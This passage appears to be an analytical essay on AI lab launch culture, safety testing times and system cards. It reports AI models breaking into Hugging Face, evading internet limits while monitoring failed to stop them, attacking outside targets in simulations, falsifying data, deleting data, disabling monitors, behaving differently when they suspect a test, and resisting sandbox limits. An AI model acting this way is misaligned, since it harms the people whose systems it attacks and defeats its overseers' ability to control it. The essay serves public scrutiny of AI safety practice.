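The scene has nearly all the elements of a ritual as Randall Collins describes it, including a phrase that people could repeat at work. But the phrase could express either joy or dread. Sutskever himself was hardly complacent about risk. He burned an effigy of an unsafe AI at a company retreat, and in 2023 he became co-leader of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That November he joined other board members in dismissing Altman, though he soon changed his mind.

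His co-leader, Jan Leike, used the phrase as a warning. Leike resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch and explained why in posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his closing appeal to the staff: "Learn to feel the AGI. Act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing."

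Leike also told his colleagues that they could "ship" the cultural change he wanted, using the software industry's word for releasing a product. According to Collins's theory, a group turns on an insider who insults its symbols. Leike avoided this by treating OpenAI's favourite phrase with respect and asking colleagues to take it more seriously than they had. A lab may be able to keep its researchers aware of danger without giving up its slogans.

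In a reply on X, Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. By then OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups.

Leike complained about priorities and resources. He didn't say that his colleagues had stopped believing AI was dangerous, and his account is consistent with all of them being as frightened as he was. Sutskever, who left the same week, wrote that he trusted OpenAI to build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". The two men had led the same team through the same launches, so their statements may differ because they reached very different conclusions or because one of them was being more polite.

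### From research lab to business

William Saunders, another member of the Superalignment team, had resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests. He described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done "in service of meeting the shipping date". Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders left because he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". Saunders is a useful witness because he had seen the problem before the party that made it widely known.

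Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years and watched it turn from a research lab into a business, a change he discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. That change probably affects how celebrations work. Researchers can celebrate a result whenever it arrives because few outsiders are waiting for it, while a business celebrates on set dates because customers, reporters and rivals know when to expect its product.

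Adler wrote in January 2025, after leaving, that the pace of AI development terrified him and that the race to build AGI was a "very risky gamble" (covered in Fortune, 2025). He went through years of launches without losing his fear, but his example can't show how many of his colleagues lost theirs.

The launch of ChatGPT shows that insiders can badly misjudge a product without any celebration to mislead them. Before the product's success and the stickers and chanting that followed, some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, according to the account Willison quoted. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. Multiplying a small risk per user by the number of users they expected would have underestimated ChatGPT's potential harm by a factor of at least ten.

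OpenAI defends frequent launches by arguing that they make AI safer. In a March 2025 post, which thezvi quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to treat even weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now expected a gradual series of more useful systems, and thought that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

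If OpenAI is right that launches produce evidence about danger, staff who feel safer after ten launches may have good reason for some of that confidence, but only if somebody studies what goes wrong. In the week after a launch, the people who know the model best may be resting, celebrating or starting on the next one.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the post. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post inclined the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Thiokol's engineers faced much the same demand for proof of danger the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, when they had reason to worry but no proof.

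### A happier account of a sprint

Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI in 2024 after co-founding a software company, and published his reflections shortly after leaving in 2025. He liked working there and reported no scandal. He thought the people he met were trying to do the right thing, and he wrote with obvious pride about the seven weeks his team spent building Codex.

The seven weeks were hard. The night before the launch, French-Owen and four colleagues stayed up until four in the morning to get the software running. They were back in the office at eight for the announcement and livestream, and then watched the first users arrive. People who have been through this understandably feel loyal to each other and to what they built, but they might also miss something. An engineer who has slept three hours is less likely to notice an odd line in a log, regardless of what she believes about AI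 or whether the team celebrates.

French-Owen wrote that OpenAI did more safety work than its online critics supposed. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical harms such as abuse, self-harm, help with biological weapons and prompt injection. Fewer people worked on whether AI systems might seek power or improve themselves out of control. If he is right, researchers can keep working on safety during a sprint but focus on the dangers that customers are likely to meet. Similarly, NASA's booster manager worried about parachutes and neglected the part that failed.

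He built a product, so he was closer to the people writing code than to those testing models for rare and dangerous behaviour. He can testify that many people worked on safety, but he was less well placed to judge whether they had enough time.

### The party that a model helped plan

The GPT-5.5 party in May 2026 reversed the order of events that had upset staff two years earlier. When OpenAI released the model, it said it had already run its full set of safety evaluations, brought in outsiders to attack the system, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early users. The invitation came about a week later, when Brockman (2026) shared Altman's post announcing the party and saying that GPT-5.5 had chosen the time, 5:55 pm on 5 May.

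Most of the invitations were for customers. Within 24 hours, more than 8,000 developers asked to come, and Codex helped choose among them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI turns its sold-out GPT-5.5 party into a monthlong Codex giveaway*. OpenAI promised food, drink and "a low-key meetup with Sam and the team behind GPT-5.5". It also gave every applicant ten times their usual Codex allowance for a month, which must have been worth more to the company as advertising than the party. Anthropic held a reception in the same city that evening, starting 55 minutes before OpenAI's party.

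Besides the toasts, GPT-5.5 had suggested a box where guests could leave ideas for its successor. Altman called this "weird emergent behavior" and found it strange enough to mention again. Landymore's *Sam Altman Frets That Frontier AI Models Are Acting Strange* treats his remarks as a sign of unease. In a safety test, a model's unexpected request would go into a report for somebody to investigate. When it becomes a funny story about a party, people may get used to models making requests, though they may also think about it later, as Altman apparently did.

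Nothing in these reports indicates what the party did to the opinions of OpenAI's staff.

### Twelve safety reports

The most detailed recent testimony is David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its current safety framework, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That averages one launch every three and a half months.

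Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks the work requires. He blames the culture more than any particular rule. He argues that Silicon Valley succeeds through extreme self-confidence, while dangerous technology calls for humility.

He mainly criticises iterative deployment. He argues that a company that releases systems and repairs them when problems appear is bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. According to 爱范儿's summary of the essay, his example is the incident in the summer of 2026 when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards but later reported that another model, still in training, had got round its internet restrictions.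 The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and airports, with what he calls "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety, or financial risk control. The company could easily check this claim, and it would be embarrassing if it were false. A former nuclear safety inspector would probably notice if a team celebrated a launch before running its tests.

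OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that the company's spokesperson also mentioned tighter security, more work with outside testers and better monitoring. That same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests, which lends some support to its reply.

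Robinson doesn't claim that his colleagues had forgotten the danger. He quotes Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, as writing that there was a real risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If a board member can write this while the company hurries on to its next launch, low risk perception can't fully explain the hurry.

Robinson's fears seem to have grown at OpenAI. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall noted that Robinson is not a programmer and did not come from the circles that have long predicted an AI catastrophe. Robinson joined in 2023 as a sceptic about such predictions and came to think that he couldn't rule them out. Marshall found him a fairly reliable narrator for that reason, but suspected that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs some of its assumptions. Robinson, who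 worked on a safety team, may have picked up his colleagues' worry in the same way that Gusterson lost his nightmares about nuclear war after living among calm weapons designers.

He had also read the bad results for twelve models, which is a better reason to worry. His essay can't separate the effect of the launches from that of the summer's incidents, and he would have seen the problems in his job whether or not anyone celebrated.

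### The objection about shares

Many readers paid more attention to Robinson's money than to his argument. 爱范儿 described a proposal on X that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most of the comments questioned his motives. One joked that he had now made enough money in AI to say what he liked about it. A few suspected that the essay was publicity for OpenAI's planned stock market listing, because calling a product frightening makes it sound powerful.

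The critics have a point about timing, because a person who leaves after his shares have made him rich gives up less than one who leaves before. A reader may fairly wonder why he waited three and a half years. Disclosure would help. But any shares he still owns give him a reason to keep quiet, since they would lose value if the public believed him and demanded slower launches, and the shares he has already sold give him no obvious reason to exaggerate. One of his defenders replied more simply that people without money can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make what someone says false.

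His wealth is irrelevant to whether the monitoring system failed to shut a model down, because OpenAI reported that failure itself. It matters more when readers assess his general judgement that the company is not careful enough, because they have to take that partly on trust.

The same article points out that expressing fear has become a way to praise a new model. People in AI now joke about being slumped on the floor as if they had just seen a nuclear explosion. Someone who hears this about every release will find it hard to tell when a colleague means it, so celebrating a launch this way could make real alarm harder to recognize.

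### Anthropic, Google and other companies

Anthropic presents itself as especially concerned with safety, so testimony from its staff would make a good comparison. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation in a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say exactly why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

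Sharma's letter is weak evidence about launches, though it is often listed alongside the complaints about OpenAI. He named no product, deadline or celebration, and he was worried about several crises besides AI. He might have had a hurried launch in mind, or a disagreement about something else. The letter doesn't describe how Anthropic marks its milestones or what its staff think afterward.

In April 2023, the journalists Davey Alba and Julia Love reported on Google's launch of its chatbot Bard, after speaking to 18 current and former employees. Staff who tried Bard before the launch had complained in internal messages. One called it a "pathological liar", and another wrote that it was worse than useless and asked the company not to launch it. Google was racing to catch up with ChatGPT and launched Bard anyway, as an experiment, while saying that responsible AI remained a top priority. The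 employees already saw Bard's faults, so their beliefs did not need changing, as was also the case with GPT-4o.

Entrepreneur also mentions departures from Elon Musk's company xAI, but a resignation alone shows very little about what a launch felt like. The most famous letters came from OpenAI, which has attracted more press attention than most AI companies, and journalists are more likely to call its former staff. Their testimony therefore can't show whether launches are calmer at xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind or the Chinese labs.

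### Who speaks and who stays silent

Suppose a company employs 3,000 people, and 1% of them conclude in a given year that it is reckless. Thirty people may resign, and if ten of them write essays, readers will hear from ten alarmed insiders and almost none of the other 2,990. Readers can't tell from the essays whether those who stayed are content, worried but convinced that they do more good inside, or just busy.

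Memory adds to the problem. Someone who has decided to resign will remember the moment at an old launch party that bothered him, as Feynman remembered Wilson moping. The same person might have remembered enjoying the party if he had stayed at the company. Saunders, Leike and Robinson all described their unease after they had decided to leave, so their accounts can't establish how worried they were on the day of any particular launch.

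Until 2024, there was also an opposite bias, towards silence or praise. Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the risks of AGI, had refused to sign. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI dropped the condition. People who left before then and stayed silent or spoke well of the company may have had a lot of money at stake. In June 2024, current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks.

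Current staff still have reasons for caution. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, whom the press described as alignment and safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, objected that it had disclosed too little for anyone to judge whether the decision was justified. Even if it was, an engineer who has kept records of odd model runs might hesitate to discuss them with a reporter.

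At OpenAI, enough worried people may have resigned to distort a survey of those who stayed. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left. Suppose 14 people on a team of 30 put the chance of disaster at 30% and the other 16 put it at 5%, for an average of about 17%. If the 14 left, the average would fall to 5%, and someone comparing surveys from before and after a big launch might attribute the whole drop to the launch.

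Interviews with people who stayed partly remedy this problem. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* draws on conversations with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, according to *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Slashdot's summary of an article adapted from the book. The article reports that Altman seemed to be trying to bypass safety procedures to save time, and that the board had learned of a breach of the company's rules on safe deployment. This larger and more varied group of witnesses also complained about haste, though it included only people who had agreed to talk to a journalist.

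Insiders' statements are safer to rely on when they go against the speaker's own interest. OpenAI's tester conceded that the GPT-4o schedule was squeezed. Robinson called the culture broken but praised the people in it. French-Owen enjoyed his sprint but described a schedule that few safety engineers would recommend. All three accounts support the view that launches at OpenAI leave people short of time. None of them mentions a colleague who thought a model was dangerous before a celebration and safe after it.

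Insiders might not have noticed if a launch celebration changed their perception of risk, and people rarely say that a party changed their minds. A tester's weekly estimates of the risk, written for her own use and long before she thought of resigning, would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

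## What release records and benchmark announcements show

AI companies date their launches and most of their safety reports, so outsiders can compare how long a company tested a model with what it told people on release day. Unlike former employees' accounts of celebrations, these records don't depend on memory. They can show what a company chose to present to its readers, including its own staff.

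### Time for testing

OpenAI has the best-documented history of testing times. In April 2025 the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares this with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should have become more cautious, not less, as its models improved.

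OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends the history to September 2026. It reports how much time OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests whether models deceive people.

| Model | Release | Time for testing | Who had that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months | Testers in general |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's own testers, for catastrophic risks |
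| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Staff and outside groups |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Three days | Apollo Research |

The table shows that some of the people looking for dangers now have very little time. It doesn't show that total testing fell from the six months in the first row to the three days in the last, because OpenAI's own staff worked on Astra for much longer than three days and several other outside groups tested it too.

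Some dangers take a while to find. Windows Central reports that testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. If testers are equally likely to find such a problem on any day, and it takes them two months on average, they would have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months, but only about a 5% chance in three days.

Better tools could make up for much of the lost testing time. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations faster. If testers now work ten times as fast, their chance of finding the problem in three days rises to about 39%. They would have to work 60 times as fast to have the same chance as in the original six months.

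OpenAI probably has sped up some kinds of test by that much. Before releasing Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier AI models, and used software to check Astra's actions for misbehaviour. At ten minutes per task, one person would have needed more than four years of full-time work to read them all. But this method only finds misbehaviour that the software can recognise.

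Other tests are getting slower because newer models can work on their own for longer. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. A group with three days could complete a test like that only once, unless it ran several copies in parallel.

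Two of Astra's outside testers said they had been short of time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete some of the tests it wanted to run. Apollo, the other tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about whether it was aligned, because the testing period was too short and because Astra remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested in about half of the runs at the highest setting.

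Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 to slow its development of frontier models after one of them broke into Hugging Face. GPT-6 Astra still came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Releases without a finished review

In late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint safety board whose job was to approve such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in 2024 that the board had not approved this one. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. After Roose's article appeared, it admitted that Bing had run small tests of an early version and that the board had reviewed them only later. Nobody announced the test at the time, so a launch event can't explain why it ran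 before the board reviewed it.

Safety reports can also come out late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, everyone outside the safety team, including most of the company's staff, hears about the high scores weeks before they can read about the hazards, even if the tests were prompt and careful.

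Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. Outsiders can't always check whether a company met this deadline. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these reports, mostly gives the date of the latest update rather than when each report first appeared.

A report that has to be ready on launch day may contain mistakes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and corrected its *System Card* (2026) two days later. Most of the corrections were trivial, such as fixing charts labelled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI's changes to the Astra card were more important. Six days after the launch, it expanded its discussion of what its alignment tests could not show, and stressed that seeing no failures does not prove a model reliable. Anyone who read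 the card only on launch day would have seen a weaker warning. Later in September, OpenAI also corrected a faulty set of health tests. Astra's score on the main test rose from 63.4% to 64.7%, so the mistake had apparently made the model look slightly worse than it was.

### Announcements and system cards compared

One way to compare what companies celebrate with what they report about danger is to examine the launch that began each company's newest generation of models in 2026, if the company published an announcement and a system card on the same day. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra meet these criteria. Google's Gemini 4 might too, but the company's list doesn't show when the model's first system card came out. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, is a useful addition because it was an ordinary upgrade.

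OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, begins by calling Astra the most intelligent and aligned model in the world. It then reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test; and 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Long sections on computer use, office work, coding and science come before the disclosure that Astra has reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Near the end, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

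The system card uses almost the reverse order. Its second sentence gives the Critical rating, which is also the first of seven points that OpenAI lists as the most important to know about the launch's safety. OpenAI also published this list separately as its *Safety overview* (2026). But only two of the seven points describe a danger that has grown, while the other five describe improvements or new protections.

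Both documents begin with Astra's ability to attack computers, but the launch post presents it as a perfect score and the card presents it as a hazard. The post also includes the Critical rating, but an employee who reads only the post first sees the ability presented as an achievement. If people judge risks from an overall feeling, that could make the rating seem less alarming when she reaches it.

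The shorter messages that announced Astra left out the hazard. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that collects them, lists cybersecurity among the fields in which the model set a record and mentions no danger. The launch video concentrated on everyday uses. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it showed Astra formatting a contract and building a game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court.

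The choice of safety results matters as well as their order. Near the top of the launch post, OpenAI describes a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, in which models facing very hard or impossible tasks had a chance to attack something outside their assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. AISI tested for the same problem differently, by giving Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

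OpenAI published AISI's finding in the system card but left it out of the launch post's table of alignment results. It had a reasonable excuse, because Astra often identified the exercise as a likely simulation, and nobody yet knows whether it would act the same way against real targets. But the same tendency could explain some of Astra's good behaviour in other tests. The launch post shows a rate of 0%, while the card shows both 0% and 12%, which gives readers a much better idea of how much is still unknown.

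Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) mentions danger sooner, with the benchmark results in its second paragraph and the risks in its third. There the company warned that people could misuse the model "to cause serious damage", then immediately described its safeguards, which it had made strict so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Possible misbehaviour by the model itself comes up later, in a short paragraph about automated tests, where Anthropic called the level of such behaviour low and similar to that of an earlier model.

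Anthropic's announcement of its November upgrade, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with the models' achievements: they designed electronic devices, solved two problems in black hole physics, and put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Safety and alignment form the fourth of five sections. In the system card, tests for catastrophic risks come right after the description of how Anthropic trained the models, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz reads these cards more closely than almost anyone, but he writes that he has done so many that he now concentrates on what is new. If a specialist skips the familiar warnings, busy employees probably do too.

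The bluntest wording comes from a launch that the selection rule didn't pick, so it can't show what is typical. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment, an incident it rated as low severity. It also wrote that the model was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* summarizes the launch in one line, which calls Fable 5.1, the version for general use, the company's most capable model for coding and knowledge work at the time and describes its research abilities as an "early glimpse" of AI's contribution to science. Many people read only a summary like this, which wouldn't be expected to mention the sandbox incident.

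All these differences may simply reflect different audiences. Companies write announcements for customers, who want to know what the product can do, and system cards for people who want to know what could go wrong. Three launches by two companies are also too few to show what the industry does, and companies that publish less about danger might look quite different.

These documents also don't show what employees believed. An employee may have been frightened while writing about the perfect score on ExploitBench, or calm while writing up the Critical rating. Journalists, at least, read both the announcement and the system card. A day after the launch, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) put Astra's scores and its ability to hide things in the same headline. A lab could learn more about its own staff from its web server logs, which would show how many employees opened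 each document on launch day.

### Best scores and worst behaviour

An accurate record score can still give people a poor idea of how a model will behave, partly because companies often report a model's best performance. OpenAI's table of results for Astra gives the model's highest score at any effort level, which sets how long it may reason before answering. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first try and 99.2% within four tries.

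A model's best performance is the right thing to measure when assessing what a criminal could do with it, because a criminal can try four times and needs to succeed only once. But the same scores can make the model look more reliable than it is in ordinary use, where a single failure may be enough to cause harm, so they are the wrong way to judge whether it will avoid a serious mistake.

Kelly and colleagues at Google measured the difference in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some AI model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The five averaged 86% when the researchers required consistently correct answers on repeated tries and on slightly altered versions of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure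 how well a model can perform and hide how poorly it can perform.

Independent mistakes alone can explain a fall of this size. If they are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time. An AI agent that takes hundreds of steps to finish a job needs a far better rate than 97% on each step, or some way to notice its mistakes.

The exam is a limited guide to danger. It was built from questions that a model had already got wrong, so models may do better on ordinary work. Problems with seeing images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and those problems matter more for a robot than for a program that edits text. A wrong answer to an easy question is also usually harmless. The study shows that a model with a high average score can still be unreliable, but it doesn't show how often that unreliability is dangerous.

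OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks comes closer to measuring that. The company's software flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of the 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour included deleting someone's data without asking and turning off a monitoring system, much like what the engineer saw in her four runs. OpenAI summarised this as roughly half as many flags, which is a real improvement. But at Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. If employees gave Astra twice as much work because it was better, they would see almost as many incidents as before, even though the celebrated safety result was true.

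OpenAI warned in the system card that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench might be inflated, because the benchmark uses old software flaws that could have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

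The second result is more worrying, though it makes a less impressive headline. The rise from Sol's 78.5% to Astra's 100% on the old version could partly reflect better memory, but the rise from 5.5% to 39.0% shows that Astra is much better at exploiting flaws that became public too late to be in its training data. The perfect score therefore gave the staff who celebrated it less reason for both pride and concern than the second result did. To OpenAI's credit, the launch post explains the problem and gives both scores, although only the 100% appears at the top.

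### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They solved or made progress on 372 problems. The next day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

The mathematics was a major achievement. By the second day, three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, a rate of only 0.4%, but that figure mostly reflects how much anyone had managed to check by then. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can verify. Those need little further checking. The other 400 or so, which OpenAI announced all at once, would take one mathematician more than three years to check at two days each.

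The announcement also drew attention to the successes. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 it solved or made progress on were about 9% of the total. Those 372 matter far more to mathematicians than the percentage does, because a correct proof is just as valuable however many other problems the model failed to solve. But someone deciding how far to trust the model's next answer needs to know the percentage and how often the model wrote a convincing proof that was wrong.

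Publishing first and checking later is defensible in mathematics, where thousands of readers can look for errors and a mistake rarely hurts anyone. It works less well for a model that can act on its own. OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts within a day, but withdrawing a faulty model after a day would not undo what it had already done on customers' computers.

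## Surveys and changes of mind: when milestones raise concern

Some researchers become more afraid when their own work succeeds. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of the one before it. Within a year, several of the people who had built it left and founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, told Fortune in 2023 that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, his group came to believe that models would keep improving almost without end as they got more computing power. They also concluded that the models needed something "in addition to just scaling the models up", by which he meant safety work.

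GPT-3 used much the same design as GPT-2, so its new abilities came mainly from its size. That was a reason to worry, because if a more dangerous model doesn't depend on a new discovery, somebody will build it as soon as they can pay for it. Amodei had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, four years before GPT-3, so the milestone seems to have changed his view of how soon the danger would come more than his view of whether it existed.

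This worry affected a launch. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could already use.

Kevin Roose of The New York Times visited Anthropic in the weeks before it launched Claude 2 in July 2023. In *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*, he describes an office full of dread. One employee was so worried about AI that he had trouble falling asleep. Another told Roose over lunch that there was a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade. Both knew they were talking to a reporter, but their remarks suggest that an approaching launch doesn't calm everyone down.

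Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind was more abrupt. His research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, and he had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, he left Google to speak freely about the danger, and told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views. New models had impressed him, including one from Google that could explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital minds have an advantage over brains, because a thousand copies of a model can each study a different subject and combine what they learn by sharing the changes to their internal numbers, while people have to teach each other by talking.

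Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, became more worried while his own company was succeeding. By the summer of 2023, ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Sutskever was spending half his time on safety, according to Karen Hao's reporting for *Empire of AI*. He told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would definitely build a bunker before it released AGI. Because he was the chief scientist, this was a real increase in the attention given to safety, which a survey of opinions would not have measured.

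None of these people were typical. Researchers who found GPT-3 reassuring had no reason to tell the press, so nobody knows how many of them there were for each researcher who, like Hinton, became more worried.

### The week of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but concern had begun earlier. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability had "added urgency" to the company's work on safeguards. The day before the launch, Lovely (2026), in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, discussed a report that OpenAI had used a training method that made Astra more capable but harder to understand. He quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside investigators of the break-in, who thought this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety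 to date".

At Thursday's press briefing, Greg Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told the same reporters that OpenAI would have to get better at monitoring such models. OpenAI had admitted in the system card to a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

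On Friday, Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson had recorded before the announcement. Brockman called Astra "our most aligned model yet". He also said that as the technology had progressed, everyone at OpenAI "feels the weight of the world on them". Yet their days look much like those at any other company, with low-level faults to fix and somebody upset about being left out of a meeting. Brockman said he tries to make sure that nobody feels alone with that weight. That must help a frightened tester, though people who share a burden may also feel less responsible for acting on it.

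Brockman recalled that in the week after GPT-4 finished training in 2022, he kept "feeling the reality of it" and was sure it would change the world. He also said that whenever OpenAI has a new model, staff see only flaws in the previous one, which is why he didn't expect people to love ChatGPT, then running on the older GPT-3.5. The same habit could distort their sense of danger, because staff who have moved on to the next model may think of the last one as a clumsy toy when millions of customers have only just started using it.

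Thompson challenged Brockman about the Hugging Face break-in. He asked why OpenAI, which had talked publicly in February about the coming wave of models that could hack, had not used them to test its own containment. Brockman replied that the tests did run inside a barrier and that some of his best engineers had built a stronger one early in the year. He said OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company, and he called this a cultural change. By his account, a frightening failure made people at OpenAI pay more attention to security, even though the company had already been worried in February.

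Later in the interview, Brockman said many of the instructions staff had written for earlier models now made Astra perform worse. He compared them to training wheels, which hinder a rider who is fast enough. Thompson asked whether this reasoning, taken far enough, would lead to AI that nobody could control. Brockman answered that OpenAI was raising its standards for safety and security along with capability, and that these were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

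### An alien mind

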